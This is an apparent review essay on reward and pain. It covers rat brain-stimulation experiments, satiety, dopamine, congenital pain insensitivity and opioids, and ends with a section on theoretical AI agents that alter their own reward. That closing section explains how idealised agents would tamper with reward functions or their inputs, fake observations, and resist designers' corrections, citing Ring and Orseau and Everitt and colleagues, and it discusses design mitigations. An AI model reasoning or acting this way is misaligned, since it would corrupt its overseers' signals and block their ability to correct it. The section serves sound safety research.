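In *Differential Effects of Postingestive Feedback on the Reward Value of Sucrose*, Conover and Shizgal (1994) gave rats a choice between electrical brain stimulation alone and the same stimulation with sugar solution in the mouth. The rats preferred the combination when the solution drained out through a tube in the stomach. When the tube was closed, they preferred it at the start of each session, but the preference then faded or reversed. A second experiment ruled out the explanation that a full stomach was simply unpleasant. Signals from the gut seem to lower the value of sugar before the brain combines it with the value of the stimulation, which would leave the value of the stimulation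 itself unchanged.

Bodily state can still affect how much an animal presses for current at some sites. At 10 microamperes, one of Olds's rats pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, but hunger made no difference at any other current tested. A castrated rat with an electrode elsewhere in the brain pressed for a weak current when it had testosterone, but didn't press even for a strong one when its testosterone was low.

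In people, bodily state can determine whether a stimulus feels good. *Sensory pleasure* (Cabanac, 1979) describes how a warm stimulus pleases someone who is too cold, and a cold one pleases someone who is too hot. The sensation itself need not change much. In monkeys, neurons at the first taste relay in the brainstem respond to sugar as strongly after a large meal as before it, while some neurons in the hypothalamus respond to the taste of food only when the monkey is hungry. The brain can therefore keep accurate information about what is in the mouth while changing only how rewarding it is.

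Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that pleasure lets an animal rank needs that have no other common measure, such as warmth and water. If so, a false reward would be especially dangerous because it would compete with every need at once, as it did in the rats that gave up both food and water.

The pleasure of eating a particular food also declines before the body has had time to absorb it. In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981), 32 people rated eight foods, ate one of them for lunch, and rated all eight again. The food they had eaten lost more appeal than the others, and these changes closely matched how much of each food people ate in an unexpected second course. In *The time course of sensory specific satiety*, the drop was largest two minutes after eating, so it probably comes from tasting the food rather than digesting it. But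 people in that experiment ate about as much in the second course whether it was the same food or a different one, so a fall in pleasure doesn't always change how much people eat.

The body also adjusts the pleasure of a taste more slowly, after the meal. *Behavioral Regulation of the Milieu Interne in Man and Rat* (Hankins, Rusiniak and Garcia, 1974) reports that an animal comes to dislike the taste of a meal that poisons it and to like the taste of one that helps it recover. The pleasure of a taste is therefore partly a prediction of how the meal will affect the body, and the actual effects later correct it.

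### Dopamine and predicted rewards

The brain also produces less of one reward-related signal when a reward is expected. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual level at the time the juice was due. These responses match a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

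As a monkey gets better at predicting a juice reward, it learns less from each one, though the juice may taste as good as ever. The monkey therefore can't keep strengthening a habit by repeating a reward it already expects.

An electrode could remove this limit by producing the error signal directly. If every press produced the same error, the prediction would rise by the same amount each time and never level off. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes a consensus that dopamine neurons play a crucial role in self-stimulation, so this may be part of the explanation. It can't be all of it, because Olds's rats pressed at steady rates for months, and their behaviour should have changed if the lever's value had kept growing.

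### Wanting and liking

An animal may work harder for a reward without enjoying it more. Researchers call the motivation to get a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking". They measure wanting by how hard the animal works for the reward. To measure liking in rats, they put a sweet or bitter solution directly into the mouth and count reactions, such as licking the lips for sugar and gaping for quinine.

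The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine would not seek or eat food, yet reacted normally to sugar in their mouths. Dopamine therefore seems to matter much more for wanting than for liking.

The distinction helps explain how the same electrode could both make a rat eat and reward it. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when experimenters turned on the current also pressed eagerly for it. If the current satisfied hunger, it should not have made the rats eat, and if it only made them hungry, they should not have pressed for it. A current that increased wanting could do both, by making food and the lever more attractive. The balance between eating and self-stimulation can also change with experience. In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation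 within the lateral hypothalamus*, Urstadt and Berridge (2020) used light to activate neurons there, which at first mostly made rats eat. After repeated sessions, the same rats ate less and stimulated themselves more.

Opioids contribute more directly to liking. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) describes small "hotspots" in the brain where opioids and some other signals strengthen rats' facial reactions to sweetness. One is in the parabrachial nucleus, the same relay in which hunger suppresses lasting pain. The brain uses opioids both to reduce pain and to increase pleasure, which is one reason opioid drugs can be addictive. A rat's facial reaction is only indirect evidence of what it feels, as paw withdrawal is only indirect evidence of pain.

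### Reward as a fall in need

In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave a mathematical account of reward that depends on need, known as homeostatic reward:

r = D(h now) − D(h next)

Here h is how far the body is from its ideal state, such as how short it is of energy, D measures how bad that is, and the reward, r, is the fall in D. Suppose D = h² and a portion of food lowers need by 0.3. Eating at a need of 0.5 lowers it to 0.2 and gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Eating at a need of 0.1 overshoots to −0.2 and gives a reward of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The same food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and slightly punishing to one that is nearly full, with the reward turning negative below a need of 0.15.

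An animal with this kind of reward can't gain by creating a need just to relieve it. If it lets its hunger grow from 0.2 to 0.5, it loses 0.21, and eating its way back to 0.2 gains only 0.21. If later rewards count for 10% less, the meal is worth 0.189, for a net loss of 0.021. Keramati and Gutkin showed that, with such discounting, getting the most reward amounts to keeping the body as close as possible to its ideal state.

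The protection fails if the animal can change its reading of the need. An animal that reset the reading from 0.5 to 0 would get a reward of 0.25 and still be starving. The formula makes the sensor the weak point instead of the reward, which helps only if the sensor is harder to tamper with.

Falling need doesn't fully explain reward either. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reviews experiments in which rats could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs. In some, the rats didn't press at all, and in others they obtained only about 30% of their normal calories. The taste of saccharin alone didn't work either, but rats did learn to press for saccharin and stomach food together. Keramati and Gutkin can answer that the brain uses taste to estimate the coming fall in need, since digestion is too slow to reward a mouthful. That fits most of these results and explains why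 sweeteners can mislead the brain for a while.

### How evolution could choose a reward function

Keramati and Gutkin's formula assumes that what counts as a need is already set in the brain. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that organisms in nature don't receive a reward function from outside, so evolution must have produced preferences inside them. Satinder Singh and colleagues studied this in the simulations already described, in which an automated search selected reward functions for fitness.

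In one simulation, food was in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent's fitness depended only on how often it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best reward functions penalized thirst as well as hunger. With unlimited time, an agent could have learned from hunger alone that it had to drink first, but real learners have short lives, and a reward for drinking gets them to the food sooner.

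A search over reward functions can discard an exploitable one only if agents find the exploit during the search. Selection could have acted against ancestors that enjoyed eating past the point of illness, but not against pressing a lever wired to the hypothalamus, because no such lever existed while rats were evolving.

Evolution can also make learning less dependent on reward. Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Breaching the Bottleneck*, simulated agents that had ten steps to reach a target and were rewarded according to how close they got. The agents saw the target's position in a randomly rotated coordinate system, so each had to learn during its life how its movements related to what it saw. They could learn through ordinary reinforcement learning or through a process that changed their neural connections using their observations and actions, without access to the reward.

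Reinforcement learning was established by the third generation, and the second way of learning began to help by the fifth. Reinforcement learning contributed very little after about 100 generations and nothing by the end of the 1,500-generation run. The final agents scored above 0.9 out of 1 within five attempts, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed more than 3,000 attempts to perform well. But when Arnold and colleagues left reinforcement learning out from the start, no useful way of learning evolved. Reward seems to have guided evolution toward what was worth learning until faster methods replaced it.

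Because the final agents no longer learned from reward, a false reward could not have misled their learning, but they could learn only the kind of task their ancestors had faced. Real animals seem to learn both with and without reward. Rats learn the layout of a maze before they find any food in it, and they associate sickness with a taste more readily than with a light or sound, but they will also learn to press a lever for almost any reward. The change was probably harder in nature than in the simulation, where the task was simple and many mutations copied what parents had learned, which biological mutations don't do.

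### Producing reward by thought

People can change their reward signals to some extent by thinking. In 2008 Mauricio Delgado's group showed people a coloured square that meant they might win money. When people thought of something calming as they saw the square, they sweated less and a reward region of the brain responded less. This kind of reappraisal mostly weakens reward signals.

Turning reward up is harder. In 2016 Jeff MacInnes, Alison Adcock and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to raise activity in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons, by imagining motivating scenes. They couldn't do it reliably until they had practised with a live display of that region's activity. Afterwards they could do it without the display, but people who had practised with a false display could not. People can therefore learn to raise this activity, which is not the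 same as pleasure, but without a scanner they seem to lack the feedback they would need to learn.

Repeatedly imagining eating a food can reduce the desire for it. In 2010 Carey Morewedge's group asked people to imagine eating 30 chocolate sweets, one at a time, and then offered them a bowl of real ones. They ate fewer than people who had imagined eating three. The sweets didn't seem less tasty to them, so the imagined eating affected wanting more than liking. Imagined food also supplies no calories, so a person who tried to live on it would lose the pleasure of it and stay hungry.

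Attention has a similar limit. Someone who concentrates on a piece of chocolate may enjoy it more, but still needs the chocolate. Masturbation is a clearer exception, since people and many other primates can produce intense pleasure this way without a partner. But they still have to stimulate the body, and males usually become less responsive for a while afterward. Natural selection seems not to have removed this access to reward, perhaps because it is self-limiting and does little harm.

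### Is access to reward more restricted than access to pain relief?

There are good reasons to expect tighter limits on an animal's control over its reward than over its pain. An animal has a reason to suppress pain only while it hurts, but it has a reason to raise its own reward at any time. Suppose a wound causes 5 units of pain and each press of a button gives 1 unit of reward. Suppressing the pain completely gains the animal at most 5 units until its next injury, while pressing the button at the rate of Olds's rat gains it 2,000 units in an hour.

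The anatomy partly fits this. The brain has a pathway that weakens nociceptive signals at their first relay in the spinal cord. It has no equally well-established pathway for creating pleasure without a stimulus. Ordinary pleasure begins with a stimulus, which the brain values according to need. The body also has nerve endings specialised for detecting damage but few for detecting benefit, though some fibres in the skin respond best to gentle stroking. One likely reason is that a burn is almost always bad, while sugar is good only for an animal that isn't full or sick. An animal could also easily exploit its own nerve if that nerve always signalled pleasure, and other animals could use the nerve to manipulate it.

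But the case is weaker than it looks, because people can't switch off a toothache at will either, and they can get pleasure by eating, playing or listening to music much more easily than they can get rid of severe pain. Pleasure is limited mainly because each source weakens with repetition, as the need passes or the stimulus becomes familiar, whereas pain relief is mainly hard to start. This difference makes sense if a brief unearned pleasure does little harm but a brief absence of pain can lead someone to reopen a wound. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, for instance by training the same people equally with live displays of their brain activity and measuring how far they could lower a pain and raise a pleasure.

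## What happens when pain is absent, persistent or suppressed by drugs

If animals do best with limited control over their pain, people should run into trouble when their pain is missing, never stops or is suppressed by drugs. These cases test the idea only partly, because only people who take painkillers have anything close to free control over their pain. People born without pain didn't choose to switch it off, and people with chronic pain are unable to. Those two cases mainly show how badly people need pain as a signal and how much harm it does when it persists.

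### Born without pain

A ten-year-old boy became well known to his local medical service for street theatre in which he put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals without feeling pain. He had died by his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house. Cox, Reimann and colleagues then studied six more children with similar histories, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan (*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, 2006).

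None of the six had ever felt pain. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or developed bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. They could feel touch, pressure, tickling and warmth. The older ones also knew what ought to hurt, and acted as if in pain after football tackles. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three Bedouin sisters with similar injuries, who had also lost toes and pulled out their own teeth.

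Each Pakistani family had a different mutation in SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7 that is abundant in nociceptors. In cultured cells, the mutant channels carried no more current than background. Mutations that make the channel overactive cause attacks of burning pain in the hands and feet after warmth or moderate exercise.

*A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* (MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues, 2021) found that mouse nociceptors can mostly still fire without the Nav1.7 channel. Sensory neurons lacking it fired normally when the experimenters heated the animal's paw, though fewer of them responded to a pinch. The main fault was in the spinal cord, where the neurons released too little of their transmitter. Triggering any release took about three times the usual current. Naloxone brought this threshold back to normal, and injecting it into the spine reversed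 76% of the mice's insensitivity to heat.

*Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice* (Minett, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) had already found that sensory neurons without the channel make more enkephalin, one of the body's own opioids. Congenital insensitivity therefore seems to be at least partly the result of constant opioid pain relief. The injury signal stops at its first relay, as it does for a few minutes in a frightened rat. The evidence in humans is more limited. Naloxone made heat feel stronger to two of the three people tested, and other researchers think that the C-fibres of people without the channel die back.

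The third person, a man who did not respond to naloxone, began in adolescence to notice a tingling when something noxious touched him, and he used it to avoid injury. The tingling grew stronger as the temperature rose above 42°C, but it was never unpleasant. So a signal may not have to hurt to protect someone who has learned what it means, though a toddler who bites its tongue has not had time to learn this.

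Sources disagree about how much the absence of pain shortens life. Sgourdou (2022), in *The Consciousness of Pain*, writes that it greatly reduces life expectancy, but Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the families they studied. Part of the disagreement probably comes from mixing different conditions. People with one related disorder also can't sweat, and according to *From the Destruction of Two Lumbar Segments to Thoracic‐Lumbar‐Pelvic Fusion*, their main cause of death in childhood is overheating. Those deaths are therefore weak evidence that lacking pain itself shortens life. The evidence from Cox and colleagues is also limited, because the six children they studied were all 14 or under, so the study can't show how long people with SCN9A mutations live.

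Medical care also makes the absence of pain look less dangerous than it would be without treatment. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, report that careful medical attention can lengthen these patients' lives. A woman described in *Functional confirmation that the R1488 variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* had three children. She also had painless fractures and a case of painless appendicitis that might well have killed her before surgery existed.

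### A weaker signal

Jo Cameron was 66 when she had an operation on her thumb at a hospital in Inverness. Patients usually find it very painful, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced one of her hips, which was severely worn but had never hurt. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) investigated why she felt so little pain. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed a burn. Her wounds healed quickly, she scored zero on an anxiety questionnaire, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also often forgot words in the middle of a sentence.

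Cameron has two genetic changes that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabinoids. One is a common variant that weakens the enzyme. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, later made the same deletion in one copy of FAAH-OUT in cultured human cells, which reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half.

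The effect seems to come in degrees in her family. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and reports some insensitivity to pain, though less than hers. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and seem to feel pain normally. This fits the idea that more anandamide means less pain, but the evidence comes from one family, and the son's insensitivity is mostly self-reported.

When the researchers tested Cameron, her sensitivity to heat was reduced but not absent. She had reached her late sixties fit and active, with two grown children. Her case suggests that a weak pain signal is much safer than none, although hers did not alert her to the problem with her hip.

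For two reasons, Cameron's case does not show that everyone could manage with as little pain. First, her fast healing made each missed injury less serious. As with the wounded animal in the invented example, a person can safely ignore wounds more often when ignoring them does less harm. Second, doctors noticed her because she had lived long enough to need joint surgery. A woman with the same genes who died in a house fire at 20 would never have been described in a case report.

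### When pain does not stop

Chronic pain lasts for months or years, sometimes long after the original wound has healed. In many animal models of chronic pain, ON-cells in the RVM become more active and OFF-cells less active, so nociceptive signals pass up the spinal cord more easily. Blocking ON-cells reverses several kinds of heightened sensitivity, so this shift probably helps maintain the pain. But Almeida and Tavares call weaker inhibition and stronger facilitation "recurrent, but not uniform" features of chronic pain, and think that a pure case of either is rare.

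Researchers can't record from ON-cells in patients, so they use an indirect test called conditioned pain modulation, which measures how much one pain reduces another. A volunteer might rate a hot probe on one arm at 60 out of 100, put the other hand in ice water, and then rate the same probe at 45. Someone with chronic pain might go only from 60 to 57. Almeida and Tavares report that results on such tests differ from normal across a wide range of pain conditions, but they warn that the results reflect the whole system rather than any one pathway.

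A weak result could also mean either that the inhibitory system has failed or that it is already fully active. A patient with a bad back arrives at the laboratory in pain, which may have triggered most of the available inhibition before the hand goes into the water. Distraction by the ice water may affect the score too.

Calling the gate "broken" seems too strong as a general description of chronic pain. If it were literally broken, nothing that works through the descending pathway should help. Yet rats with nerve injuries still got placebo relief after training with a painkiller, and that relief involved the descending pathway. Hunger and the smell of a fox also reduced lasting pain in mice, through a different circuit. In these animals the brain could still turn pain down, but ordinary life in a cage did not trigger this.

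Another possibility is that the brain errs toward caution, because assuming too early that a wound has healed can do more harm than guarding it too long. Sgourdou argues similarly that excessive sensitivity to pain is far more common than the absence of pain, which makes evolutionary sense because excessive sensitivity threatens survival less. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Almost any inflammation or nerve damage can make a person too sensitive, while the SCN9A disorder requires two faulty copies of one gene, so excessive sensitivity would be more common even if natural selection favored neither.

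Pain that lasts for ten years is also hard to explain as caution, unless the person never gets evidence that the caution is no longer needed. This could easily happen, because someone who stops bending a sore back never finds out that it can now bend safely.

In some patients, chronic pain simply results from continuing injury. An arthritic joint keeps sending signals regardless of what the brainstem does, and so do nociceptors with an overactive Nav1.7 channel. Researchers can test this explanation against the others by measuring pain modulation before and after surgeons remove the source of the pain, for instance by replacing a hip. If modulation recovers after the surgery, the pain probably weakened it. If modulation was already weak before people developed pain, the weakness is more likely to have been a cause. "Chronic pain" covers many diseases, so uncertainty about the cause is more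 justified for the category as a whole than for any one patient.

### Relief from outside

Morphine acts on the same circuit as the body's own opioids, but the body doesn't control when or where it acts. The body releases its own opioids at particular places, usually for a short time, when an animal faces a threat or expects relief. Morphine reaches receptors throughout the brain, spinal cord and gut, and acts for hours whether or not there is any danger. So it also slows breathing and causes constipation, and it keeps relieving pain even if the wound gets worse.

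Cells exposed to an opioid for a long time adapt in ways that oppose it. Suppose a wound produces 60 units of pain and a dose removes 40, leaving 20. After some weeks, adaptation adds 25, so the same dose leaves 45. The patient now needs a larger dose to get the original relief, which is called tolerance. If the patient stops suddenly, the drug's effect disappears before the adaptation does, and the pain rises to 85. This increased pain is part of withdrawal, as are symptoms such as agitation and diarrhoea.

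In opioid-induced hyperalgesia, people become more sensitive to pain while still taking the drug. In the example, this would happen if adaptation added more than 40, so that pain on the drug exceeded the original 60. A higher dose can overcome tolerance but may make hyperalgesia worse. Doctors struggle to tell the two apart because patients report more pain in both cases, as they also do when their disease has progressed. This makes hyperalgesia much easier to demonstrate in laboratory animals than in the clinic.

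Tolerance also occurs without drugs. The opioid relief that rats got from intermittent shock faded with repetition. An animal that found a way to trigger its own relief every day would presumably get less and less of it, which is a useful limit. A person taking painkillers can make up for tolerance by taking a larger dose, which a rat can't do with its own enkephalin.

Opioids act on reward as well as pain, and once withdrawal begins, the next dose is also rewarding because it ends the withdrawal. The person is then a little like a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain, except that the reward weakens with use and stopping hurts. *Review of Risk Factors for Opioid Misuse and Addiction Following Traumatic Injury* lists persistent use, misuse and addiction among the risks of treating injuries with opioids.

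Even painkillers that aren't addictive can make people protect an injury less. Sgourdou cites evidence that arthritic joints deteriorate faster in patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs. Perhaps these patients put more weight on joints that no longer hurt, but people with worse joints are also more likely to take the drugs.

### Morphine and the memory of a wound

A rat's own opioids limit how much fear it learns from a shock, so morphine given soon after a wound might limit what a person learns from it. *Morphine Use after Combat Injury in Iraq and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Holbrook, Galarneau and colleagues, 2010) looked for such an effect in the records of 696 US personnel wounded between 2004 and 2006 without serious brain injuries. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a trauma and remain on guard long afterwards, developed in 30% of the 493 who received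 morphine during early treatment and in 47% of the 203 who did not.

That is an odds ratio of 0.47, meaning the odds of PTSD were about half as high with morphine. Adjusting for age, the severity and cause of the injury, amputation and mild brain injury hardly changed the figure. In another analysis, which used a score for how conscious each patient was, the association was weaker, with an odds ratio of 0.66.

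But medics didn't choose at random who received morphine. PTSD developed in 24% of the most severely injured patients and 39% of the least severely injured. If the badly wounded also received more morphine, whatever protected them could make morphine look protective. Adjusting for severity removes this problem only to the extent that the score measures severity accurately. Holbrook and colleagues also did not adjust for how much pain the patients were in. There was no clear effect of dose either. PTSD developed in 40% of patients given low doses, 40% of those given moderate doses and 23% of those given high doses, and the differences were not statistically significant. Those rates are hard to reconcile with 30% overall, so the dose figures may cover only some of the patients.

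Melcer, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Glasgow Coma Scores, Early Opioids, and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Among Combat Amputees*, compared morphine with fentanyl, another opioid, among patients with early drug records.

| | PTSD after any morphine | PTSD after fentanyl only |
|---|---|---|
| With brain injury | 2 of 32 (6%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Without brain injury | 10 of 51 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

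The typical doses of the two drugs were about equally strong as painkillers, so if pain relief prevented PTSD, fentanyl should have worked as well as morphine in both rows. PTSD was also rare among amputees who received neither drug, at 2 of 30 (7%), though half of those 30 patients had lost consciousness and may have remembered less of what happened. Because the groups are small, these results do little more than cast doubt on the idea that pain relief prevented PTSD.

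Other evidence is just as mixed. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* mentions animal studies in which morphine disrupted the memory of a place where a shock had occurred, but says that the human studies can't separate this effect from ordinary pain relief. *Use of Single Prolonged Stress to Model Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Rodents* reports that morphine worked better in stressed rodents a day after the stress than immediately after it. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that morphine stops the memory from forming. The same review says that long-term opioid use worsens PTSD symptoms.

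A randomised trial could settle part of this without leaving anyone in pain, by assigning wounded people to one of two equally strong painkillers. Someone blown up on a road in Iraq may learn to fear every road, and a drug that prevented this would help them. But the trial would need to measure how well patients recognise real danger as well as whether they develop PTSD, because the military records don't show whether patients who received morphine became worse at recognising it.

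### Timing, dose and reversibility

How long pain relief lasts seems to matter at least as much as how strong it is. A person who felt every injury at half strength for a year would probably still drop a hot pan. Someone who felt pain normally for six months and then felt none for the next six would lose the same amount of pain overall, but would get burned repeatedly in the second half of the year, like the children in Pakistan.

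The harm from not feeling pain also depends on age. Those children did much of the damage to their mouths before they were four, when they had little knowledge to use in place of pain. An adult who lost the ability to feel pain would at least know that hot stoves burn.

Ending pain relief doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. Naloxone can make heat hurt more in an adult born without Nav1.7, but it can't undo earlier injuries such as a bitten tongue. Stopping an opioid after long-term use exposes the body's adaptation to it. Natural relief mostly avoids both problems because it is short. It lasted less than ten minutes in the restrained fish and under a minute in the placebo mice, which leaves little time for a wound to get worse or for cells to adapt. Chronic pain suggests that increases in pain also need to end, because heightened sensitivity protects a fresh wound but only disables the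 person once the wound has healed.

None of this shows that choosing relief is harmful in itself. Patients who have surgery under general anaesthetic choose to feel nothing during the operation, and are usually better off for it. But the anaesthetic wears off within hours, and until then other people look after the wound.

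## The theory of AI agents that can alter their own reward, 2011 to 2022

Olds's rats needed an experimenter to implant the electrode, but a capable AI agent might be able to alter its reward without help, because the reward often comes from a program on a computer the agent can reach. From 2011, theorists worked out what such an agent would do if nothing stopped it. They studied ideal agents that plan perfectly, so their results describe what an agent would have reason to do. A real program may be too weak to do it, or may not be that kind of agent.

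### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device called a delusion box. Everything an agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program it to change those observations in any way. A camera with a picture taped over the lens would be a crude version. They considered what four variants of AIXI would do with the box. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would seize control of its own reward channel.

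The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is about 71% for an agent that averages 0.6.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to succeed soon, so it programs the box to display those observations whenever that is quicker than actually reaching the goal. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce a sequence that is trivial to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, because it looks for observations that rule out as many theories about the world as possible, and it learns nothing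 about the world from observations it made itself.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world with a fake one, so they can no longer see the real one. The reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite one number and can still see everything else. This matters if something in the world can damage the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it gets full reward as long as the code survives. Some of Rossi and Stutz's rats ignored food while they pressed for current, but an agent that planned far enough ahead would take good care of itself and the lever. It would probably endanger people more than itself.

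Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, but that doesn't follow from their results. An agent that never deludes itself may still do nothing that people want, and one that cares only about learning might take apart whatever it finds most informative.

### Judging the future by present or future utility

The delusion box changes what an agent observes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers an agent that can instead rewrite its utility function, the rule it uses to score how well things are going. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program with a bug. If the agent types a certain command instead of a move, its utility becomes 1 whatever happens next. Whether it types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge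 the future.

Suppose the agent has ten steps left. Working on the task gives a reward of 0.6 per step. Tampering takes one step, which gives no reward, and the new reward function then gives 1 per step.

| How the agent judges the future | Value of working | Value of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have at the time | 6 | 9 |
| By its present function, knowing that it would stop working | 6 | 0 |
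| By its present function, assuming that it would keep working | 6 | 5.4 |

Everitt and colleagues call the first agent hedonistic, and it tampers. They call the second realistic. It foresees that every action will be worth 1 after the change, so it will have no reason to go on with the task, and its present function assigns no value to the nine idle steps that would follow. They call the third ignorant because it overlooks how the change would affect its later behaviour, so it expects to lose only the step that tampering takes. In their model the change takes no time, so the ignorant agent would expect 6 either way and might make the change by accident, as a Mars rover might damage its computer by driving into a rock.

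Even the hedonistic agent tampers only if it has enough time left to benefit. With two steps left, tampering would yield a total reward of 1 and working would yield 1.2, so the agent keeps working. With three steps left, tampering would yield 2 and working 1.8, so it tampers.

They proved general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, setting its utility to the maximum is always an optimal policy. A realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard had shown something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, and it doesn't require anyone to punish or block self-modification. Animals have limited access to their reward signals, whereas the realistic agent has complete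 access and no reason to misuse it.

The same reasoning makes a realistic agent resist correction. Suppose its designers gave it the wrong function and plan to replace it after the fourth step. Judged by the present function, accepting the correction is worth at most 2.4 if the agent does none of the old task afterwards, and preventing the correction is worth 6. An agent whose function is meant to improve through learning has a similar reason to stop the learning. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a benevolent goal would not remove the problem, because an agent that was sure of its goal could still gain by making people less likely to override it, without hurting anyone. An agent that was unsure of its goal might prefer to let people override it.

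Judging outcomes by the present utility function also protects only that function. The chess agent's original utility is the reward that the chess program sends it, so a realistic agent would leave its utility function alone but could still rewrite the chess program to report a win after every move.

### Tampering with the function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) separated these two problems. A reward function turns information about the world into a number. An agent tampers with the function if it improperly changes how that number is calculated, either by editing the code or by interfering with the feedback that people use to train the function. For example, it might send itself a fake update from the manufacturer. An agent tampers with the input if it leaves the function alone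 and corrupts the information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a faulty GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

Neither is the same as exploiting a badly chosen reward, as when a robot rewarded for moving without hitting anything learns to drive in circles.

Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what, to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes each decision. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

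In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's action today affects tomorrow's state of the world, which affects tomorrow's reward. The designer wants the agent to earn reward this way. If the agent can alter its reward function, its action can also affect tomorrow's reward by changing that function. An agent that calculates all future rewards with its present function can't gain reward directly from such a change. But it still has a reason to resist correction, because tomorrow's function affects its decisions tomorrow, which affect the world and therefore the rewards that today's function assigns.

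If a diagram has no path, there is no incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effect along it might be zero. The diagrams are also reliable only if they include every arrow. For example, a reward function that other agents can read can affect the world directly, so an agent might change its function to persuade the others that it will cooperate.

Designers can remove the incentive to resist correction by making the agent plan as if it would choose all its later actions by its present function, even though it won't. The agent then expects 6 whether or not they intend to correct it after the fourth step, so it gains nothing by stopping them.

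Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Two tiles let the agent switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1, and the user corrects the function if the agent passes by. A standard agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function and plans for changes to that function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that also uses its current function but ignores future changes makes no effort to avoid the user, so its function is corrected on the way and it collects diamonds.

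| Design | Incentive it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the present function and plan for changes to it | To corrupt the function | The agent resists correction |
| Judge by the present function and ignore future changes | To influence the function at all | The agent doesn't protect the function from accidents and may undo its own earlier work |
| Learn what the user intends from the user's feedback | To bias the feedback | Wrong assumptions about the feedback can make the agent ignore a valid correction |
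| Use the function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe way of acting | To steer what the function becomes | The calculation is hard, and the agent may ignore real updates |
| Base reward on the whole history of actions and observations | To corrupt the input | Someone must write a function that recognises tampering |
| Base reward on what the agent believes about the world | To corrupt the input | The function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly |

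The two designs that learn or estimate the right function give the agent a reason to gather information. This is usually welcome, but the agent could go as far as interrogating its user by force.

Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera still knows that there is no diamond, so the picture would not increase its reward. But it is difficult to write a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. If one version of the agent's model stores 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version stores it as (0.1, 0.9), a function written for the first version will reward the opposite behaviour in the second. The agent might also find beliefs that the function misreads.

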